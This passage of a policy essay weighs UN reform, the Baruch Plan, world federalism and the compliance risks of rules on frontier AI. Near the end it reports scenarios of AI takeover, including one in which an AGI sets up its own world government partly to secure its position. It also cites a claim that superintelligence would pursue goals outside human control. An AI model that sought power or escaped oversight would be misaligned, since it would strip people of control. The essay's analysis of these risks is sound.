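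Neither precedent shows how to bring in powerful states that refuse to join. The US Constitution at first applied only between the states that had ratified it, and Rhode Island joined in 1790 under threat of being treated as a foreign country in trade. The UN began with the support of the strongest powers. A new charter without the United States and China would leave their AI developers outside it, just as a treaty without them would.

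### The danger of losing existing rules

Some governments fear that a conference would let others weaken existing commitments on human rights and gender equality. The coalition answers that the Charter cannot change unless two thirds of members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, ratify the amendment. This is reassuring about formal amendments, but it means the coalition relies on the veto to block bad changes while expecting political pressure to overcome it for good ones.

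Ryan points out that ratification does not protect against a non-binding declaration. For example, a majority at the conference could declare that every state has a sovereign right to develop AI as it chooses. A government opposed to inspections would then quote the declaration for years. Ryan recommends that members agree on the scope beforehand and open the conference by reaffirming the Charter's purposes and principles.

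### Reform without amendment

Hathaway and colleagues argue that reformers should reinterpret the Charter instead of trying to amend it. They identify nine past episodes of reinterpretation. In their account, a crisis exposes a weakness in the Charter, and someone proposes a new reading of it. Governments argue over the proposal, and the new reading becomes established if they keep acting on it.

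The Assembly gained a larger role in this way. The Uniting for Peace resolution of 1950 lets it hold an emergency session if the Council fails to act. Since 2022 a veto in the Council has automatically led to an Assembly debate within ten working days. These procedures quickly produce a public verdict, but only as a recommendation. In March 2022 the Assembly voted 141 to 5 to demand that Russia withdraw from Ukraine, but Russia did not comply.

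Hathaway and colleagues propose automatic consequences for states that use force unlawfully. If the Assembly or an expert body found that a state had done so, the state could lose committee seats, UN posts for its citizens and the right to speak in the Assembly's main debate. The Assembly could adopt a similar rule for AI that would apply when a treaty's inspectors found a violation. State A would then face some penalty even if it or an ally had a veto.

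The penalty would be small compared with the possible gain from a more powerful model. Hathaway and colleagues include suspension from the UN among the possible consequences, but the Charter requires the Security Council to recommend suspension, and any permanent member can veto that. In 1974 Britain, France and the United States vetoed a proposal to expel South Africa over apartheid. The General Assembly, which had already rejected the South African delegation's credentials, then barred the delegation from the Assembly's meetings. The Assembly could embarrass an AI power in the same way, but it could not order anyone to stop selling chips to that country.

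The coalition wants both kinds of reform. It accepts that narrow changes can bring urgent improvements, but says they cannot update the Charter as a whole. Ryan adds that governments could use a conference to agree on interpretations as well as amendments. For example, they could agree to apply Article 27(3) consistently. It requires a Council member to abstain when it is a party to a dispute that the Council is trying to settle peacefully, but members have rarely applied it. If they did, State A could not vote on a recommendation that it let inspectors into the data centre. It could still veto sanctions, because the duty to abstain does not cover decisions under Chapter VII.

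## Whether full compliance would require a world federation

A reformed UN would still give most of its orders to governments, and one as powerful as the American or Chinese government could refuse them. World federalists therefore propose a world federation, in which states unite under a common government that makes and enforces law directly on people and companies in a limited list of matters. If that list included frontier AI, federal inspectors could enter the data centre in State A, and a federal court could order the arrest of the developer's managers, even if State A's government objected.

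### Four kinds of world authority

People use "world government" for a federation, but also for arrangements that most federalists reject.

| | What it controls | What states keep | Nearest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **World federation** | A list of matters fixed in a constitution | Everything not on the list | The United States, on a smaller scale |
| **Unitary world government** | Any matter it chooses | Only what it leaves them, and it can take that back | France, on a national scale |
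| **Domination by one power** | Whatever that power can impose | Whatever it tolerates | The Roman Empire around the Mediterranean |
| **Single-task authority** | One subject, such as atomic energy | All other powers, including their armies | The body proposed in the Baruch Plan of 1946 |

A federation represents both people and states. In the United States, voters elect the House of Representatives directly, while the Senate represents the states, as the University of Louisville's *On Federalism and the Nature of the Union* explains.

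According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006), the legal scholar Richard Falk defines world government as requiring compulsory third-party settlement of all disputes, disarmament of states, a global legislature backed by enforcement, and some central leadership. An authority with a single task could operate without most of these.

### The Baruch Plan

The best-known proposal for a single-task authority is *The Baruch Plan* (1946), a speech the American financier Bernard Baruch gave to the UN's Atomic Energy Commission less than a year after the bombing of Hiroshima. He proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every atomic activity that could endanger world security, and license and inspect the rest. The authority would also have the exclusive right to do research on atomic explosives.

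Baruch expected ownership to make inspection easier. If the Authority alone could lawfully run plants that produced bomb material, inspectors who found anyone else running one would have proof of a breach without having to work out what the plant was for.

He also wanted swift penalties for five offences, including illegal possession of a bomb and wilful interference with the Authority's work. He suggested that the UN could punish individuals on the principles of the Nuremberg trials. A country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, he warned, which left little time for debate. He therefore proposed that the permanent members lose their veto in this one field, so that no one could use it to protect countries that broke their agreements.

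The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied that sanctions without a veto would contradict the UN Charter and undermine the Security Council, according to Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The two governments also disagreed about when to disarm. *The Manhattan Project* recounts that the United States would give up its bombs only once the system of control was working, whereas the Soviet Union wanted to abolish atomic weapons first. Either order required one side to trust the other during the transition. Perhaps no terms would have worked. The Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable.

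At the end of December 1946 the commission backed a version of the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. In June 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution approving the commission's proposals. It tested its own bomb 14 months later.

Some campaigners want to apply the same idea to AI. Rufo Guerreschi leads the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, which says it has brought together ten non-governmental organisations. An AI authority could copy Baruch's method of inspection by owning every data centre above a certain size, so that any large centre it did not own would be evidence of a breach. But unlike plants that make bomb material, which have few other uses, large data centres also run ordinary services for banks, hospitals and millions of other customers, so the authority would have to manage a substantial part of the world economy.

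Baruch also insisted that his Authority had to lead the world in atomic knowledge so that it could recognise misuse. By the same reasoning, an AI authority might have to build the most capable models itself. Whoever controlled that authority would then have the power that the treaty was supposed to keep from any single state. An article published by the IAEA described the 1946 proposal for international ownership as "an embryo of world government".

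### Hamilton's case for law that reaches individuals

Federalists want to go beyond a single-task authority because of an argument Alexander Hamilton made in December 1787, while urging New York to accept the new American constitution. In *No. 15. The Insufficiency of the Present Confederation to Preserve the Union*, one of the Federalist Papers, he argued that the existing Confederation was weak because it made laws for states instead of individuals. Congress could ask the 13 states for soldiers and money, but it could not raise either from citizens. Its resolutions were binding in theory, but in practice they were "mere recommendations which the States observe or disregard at their option."

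Hamilton argued that a law without a penalty is only advice. A government can impose a penalty through courts or by armed force. Courts can order the arrest of a person but not of a state, so an authority that legislates only for states must send an army against those that disobey, and every breach risks a war.

Suppose State A's developer ignored an order to halt its training run. A federal court could send marshals for a handful of managers, most of whom would probably give in. A treaty organisation would have to pressure all of State A, whose government could rally the public against foreign interference. Hamilton also thought that groups care less about their reputation than individuals do, because their members share the blame.

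In Federalist No. 15, Alexander Hamilton recalled that people had once expected common interest to produce "a full compliance" with Congress's requests. Instead, some states contributed less than their share, and the others began to ask why they should do more, until all of them had withdrawn their support, one after another.

Besides the courts and armies that Hamilton considered, a union can enforce its rules by withholding money, as the EU has done with Hungary and Poland. But that works only against members that need something from the union, so the threat of force would matter more against the United States or China.

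### Clark and Sohn's plan for world law

After the Second World War, federalists applied Hamilton's reasoning to the whole world. One of the most detailed plans was *World Peace through World Law* (1958), by the lawyer Grenville Clark and the Harvard law professor Louis Sohn. They drafted it as a set of amendments to the UN Charter. Baratta, in *The Clark-Sohn Plan*, describes its main parts:

- The world's people would elect the General Assembly, which would take over the main responsibility for peace.
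- An Executive Council without a veto would replace the Security Council.
- States would give up all their armed forces over ten years, until only a World Peace Force had weapons.
- World courts would try individuals who broke the disarmament laws, including heads of government.

Clark and Sohn also wanted a World Equity Tribunal for political disputes that ordinary courts could not settle. Its 15 members would recommend a solution, which would become binding if four fifths of the General Assembly accepted it.

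Baratta notes that people generally regard Clark and Sohn's plan as a minimal plan of world government, because it aimed only to abolish war. It did not cover AI, but it made the Charter easier to amend so that the UN's powers could grow, and a later majority could have added AI or many other subjects.

No government adopted the plan, although Baratta credits the book with contributing to a wider movement for disarmament. In September 1961 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a joint statement of principles for further talks, known as McCloy-Zorin after its two negotiators. Baratta calls it a complete plan, but the two governments had not settled whether inspectors could check the weapons each side kept as well as those it destroyed. A search for undeclared chips would raise the same question.

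### The argument applied to AI

The federalist case for AI has three premises:

1. A breach by one developer, anywhere, could harm everyone.
2. Some states will gain more from a breach than any penalty could cost them.
3. Only a common government with jurisdiction over individuals, and with more force than any member state, can remove the option of a breach.

If all three are true, no treaty between independent states can guarantee safety.

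Many people who do not want a world government accept the first premise. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* warns that superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than humans, would pursue its own objectives outside human control, and calls for a treaty to ban it. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20%, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

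However, a training run above a legal limit is not a disaster in itself. The new model might be only slightly better than the permitted ones, its developer might keep it under control, or other developers' models might help to contain it. Federalists can reply that even a small chance of an irreversible disaster matters a great deal, and that people may be unable to contain a much more capable system. This is a fair reply, but it means that how much the world should give up to prevent a breach depends on how likely the breach is to end in disaster.

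The second premise is plausible if an AI lead could bring lasting military superiority. Critics can answer that rivals can impose stronger penalties than trade sanctions. According to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), Eric Schmidt, Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that a state openly seeking a monopoly on superintelligence would provoke sabotage, including attacks on its data centres. A government could also hold back because it fears losing control of its own model.

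Rivals cannot sabotage a project they have not found, and an attack on a nuclear power's data centre could start a war. The fear of losing control would have to restrain every capable government, because the premise holds if even one is confident enough to go ahead. The premise is therefore a serious possibility for the United States and China, but much weaker for countries that depend on imported chips.

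Critics of the third premise can point out that national law already reaches individuals. *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Senator Sanders's office, describes an American bill that would punish violations with up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. If every country with large data centres enforced a similar statute, executives would face personal penalties without a world government. That could stop a company from acting against its government's wishes, but it would not help if State A's defence ministry had ordered the run, because State A's prosecutors would be unlikely to bring a case.

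A federation is therefore most useful when the offender is a member state, but then the federation must be stronger than that state. A world court could not have an executive arrested in California if the American government objected and still had its army and nuclear weapons. Clark and Sohn proposed to solve this problem by disarming every country. A federation that fully satisfied the third premise would have to do something similar, so states would give up far more than large training runs.

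Controlling the factories that make advanced chips would be a less drastic way to limit what states can do. An authority with only that task could do this without disarming its members. But it would not control chips that companies had already sold, and someone with an army would have to protect the factories.

### When members defy a federal government

Members of a federation can still disobey the federal government. In 1832 South Carolina declared federal tariffs void within its borders. Congress authorised the use of force but also lowered the tariffs, and the state backed down. Less than 30 years later, 11 southern states seceded, and the war that followed killed more than 600,000 people. In Ethiopia, the region of Tigray held an election in September 2020 that the federal authorities considered unlawful. A civil war began two months later, and by some estimates hundreds of thousands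 died.

Defiance can also continue after the federal government wins. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas used the National Guard to keep nine Black students out of a Little Rock high school that a federal court had ordered to admit them. President Eisenhower sent soldiers to escort them in. The next year the governor closed the city's high schools.

The US federal government sometimes tolerates disobedience by states. Colorado and Washington voted in 2012 to allow the sale of recreational cannabis, which federal law prohibited. Federal prosecutors mostly left licensed shops alone, since enforcement would have required many more federal officers and a political fight with the states.

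Federal courts normally enforce federal law on individuals, much as Hamilton hoped. But when a member government organises resistance to that law, federal leaders must choose between force and compromise, which is close to the choice he wanted to avoid. Enforcement also depends on their will to act, so a world federation with a strict AI law might overlook a breach by a powerful member if the alternative were war.

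### Why full compliance is the wrong measure

No legal system achieves full compliance. Countries with effective police forces still have murders, and nobody concludes that their laws against murder have failed. A rule on AI has to make breaches rare and limit the damage from those that occur.

Suppose ten developers are each capable of a forbidden training run. If each has the same yearly chance p of carrying one out, and they act independently, the chance of no breach in ten years is

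P = (1 − p)^(10 × 10)

| Yearly chance of a breach by each developer | Chance of no breach in ten years |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 37% |
| 0.1% | about 90% |
| 0.01% | about 99% |

A developer with a 1% yearly risk of breaking the rule would normally keep it for decades, which most regulators would regard as excellent. With ten such developers, a breach within ten years is still more likely than not. Reducing each one's yearly risk to 0.1% would make a breach much less likely but would not rule it out, and neither would a world federation unless it reduced the risk to zero. If cheaper training increased the number of developers to 50, a yearly risk of 0.1% each would give only about a 61% chance of no breach in ten years.

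Real developers would influence one another. If most of their risk came from a shared cause, such as the outbreak of a war, breaches would tend to happen together, and a decade without any would be more likely than the formula implies. But a first breach might lead other developers to abandon the rule, as the American states did under the Confederation.

The chance of serious harm is a better measure than the chance of a breach. Suppose each developer's yearly risk of a breach is 1%, but inspectors and governments stop nine in ten breaches before they do serious damage. Each developer's yearly risk of a damaging breach is then 0.1%, and the chance of a decade without one is again about 90%. Stopping nine in ten breaches before they do serious damage therefore protects people as much as preventing nine in ten from occurring.

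A world federation might be better than a treaty at detecting violations and responding to them. Its inspectors could enter a site without the host government's permission, and its courts could act within hours. But a treaty with good inspections and penalties prepared in advance might provide much of the same protection. The case for a federation depends on whether the additional reduction in risk would outweigh the federation's drawbacks.

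### Tyranny, permanence and the transition

Immanuel Kant made the classic case against a single world power in the 18th century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that laws lose their effect as a government's territory grows, and that a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and finally collapse into anarchy. He preferred a voluntary union of free states, without state-like power over its members. But he still regarded a world republic as the ultimate ideal, so his warning applies more directly to domination by one ruler than to a democratic federation.

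Even a democratic federation could become a tyranny. People living under a national dictatorship can sometimes flee, organise opposition from abroad or get help from foreign governments, but none of this would be possible if one government ruled everywhere. The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr worried that a world government would have to use authoritarian methods if people did not first develop a stronger sense of community.

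Federalists answer that a constitution can restrict the common government to a few subjects, and that elections and independent courts can keep it within those limits. This is less convincing for AI than for nuclear weapons, because as training became more efficient, federal inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller machines, and perhaps the research itself. Inspections that began with a few hundred data centres could eventually extend to ordinary offices and homes.

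A bad world government might also be very hard to remove. Overcoming Bias' *Is World Government Inevitable?* takes imperial China as a warning and cites a study that attributes the empire's endurance to its strong ideology. The comparison is imperfect, because the Chinese empire broke up several times and foreign armies conquered it more than once. But a world government would have no foreign rivals. Loyal AI systems could also replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse a tyrant's orders.

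A federation's small yearly risks would also add up. If it had a 0.5% chance each year of becoming a permanent tyranny, the chance would be about 5% over ten years and 39% over a century. Nobody knows the real figure, but a federation that made AI safer for a decade could still be a bad choice if people could never replace it.

Creating a world federation could also be dangerous. Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought that only a revolution could unite Europe's states, and that the revolution might do more harm at once than the union would prevent for ages. In 1950 Bertrand Russell argued that force or the threat of it would be necessary. He wanted the English-speaking countries to build an alliance and eventually threaten any great power that refused to join, even if the result was war. A war against a country with nuclear weapons could cause the kind of catastrophe the federation was meant to prevent.

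A peaceful route to a world federation through the UN would require amendments that any permanent member of the Security Council can block. Public support alone does not overcome such obstacles. In March 1951, 49% of Americans favoured strengthening the UN into a world government that would control all countries' armed forces, including their own, and 36% were against, but no such government followed. A state that expected an AI federation to take away its right to train large models might also hurry to finish a model before the law took effect.

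### How an AGI project could become a world government

A world government might also arise without anyone choosing to create one. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. The project's managers would have to decide which instructions the system should follow, and Forethought expects them to keep the final say.

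If the AGI then improved itself fast enough, the project could soon have a superintelligent system. Forethought speculates that this system could automate almost the whole economy, build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and prevent rivals from developing their own superintelligence. The project's leaders would then decide what happened to everyone else, and would share their power only if they chose to.

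The argument assumes that progress would be very fast, continue for a long time and remain within one project. If rivals caught up in a few months, or the project still needed foreign chips, other countries could keep some control. Forethought admits that nobody knows how fast or concentrated such progress would be. The argument also assumes that people can make the AI follow their instructions. Straus (2025), in *AI will create a World Government*, instead expects an AGI to set up its own government, partly to secure its position.

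Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely developer to become a world government, because its own state could take it over. A project run by several governments would be harder for outsiders to resist, since it could include the whole chip supply chain and more military power. Yet Forethought also argues that the possibility of an accidental world government makes a multilateral project more desirable, because the governments could check one another if one became authoritarian. A multilateral project might therefore reduce the risk of dictatorship while making a world government more likely.

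Forethought would give power over the project to a coalition of democracies, with fixed voting shares that partly reflect population. If votes followed changes in population, a country could gain control by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. If every country had one vote, about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. Forethought holds these suggestions weakly and does not claim they are right all things considered.

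A serious objection to the coalition's membership is that most of the world's people might have no vote over a project that could come to rule them. Forethought replies that the United States would probably refuse a global democracy, and that a coalition would still be far better than rule by one person. In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, it acknowledges that such a project would be less legitimate than one led by the UN and less likely to include China, whose absence could lead to a race or a conflict.

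Forethought also recommends a temporary agreement that members would have to renegotiate after a set number of years. Its precedent is Intelsat, an international satellite organisation that began under interim arrangements in 1964. A state dissatisfied with Intelsat could try to launch its own satellites, but if an AGI project had become stronger than every government, nobody could compel its leaders to renegotiate.

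Outsiders who expected this might steal the model's weights, neglect safety to catch up or attack the project. Forethought therefore wants the project to offer them major benefits and credibly promise to respect their sovereignty. The promises would be hard to believe for the reason Hamilton gave: no court could enforce them. Chips that stopped working without other countries' approval might make the promises more credible, if the project could not quickly build replacements.

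Forethought's scenario strengthens one argument for a federation. A federation's risks look more acceptable if the realistic alternative is domination by the first successful project rather than today's system of independent states. But this argument depends on the same uncertain assumptions as the scenario about how quickly one project could pull ahead.

### What world federalists want for AI now

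The World Federalist Movement, the largest federalist network, with 48 member organisations, is not asking governments to create a federation before they regulate AI. It adopted a policy on AI at its congress in November 2025. According to its *World Federalist Congress promotes global governance measures* (2025), the movement supports a legally binding global convention, negotiated through a process open to all countries. In the meantime, it also supports regional and bilateral measures, including the Council of Europe's convention and a possible agreement between the United States and China.

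The movement does most of this work through the Global AI Governance Alliance, which it helped found. It also belongs to Guerreschi's coalition for a Baruch Plan. A separate group, the Atlas Movement, wants an immediate pause on superintelligence, with global verification and a regulatory agency under the UN.

World federation remains the movement's long-term goal. WFM-IGP's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) describes the group's mission as better global governance "leading to democratic world federation". The 2025 congress backed a UN parliamentary assembly and the campaign to review the UN Charter. The assembly could begin without amending the Charter, according to Democracy Without Borders' *World federalists champion broad agenda for global change* (2025). Robert Whitfield, who leads the movement's work on AI, called global governance urgent. A treaty between the United States and China would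 fall far short of what Clark and Sohn wanted, but the two governments could conclude one before the rest of the world agreed on a constitution.
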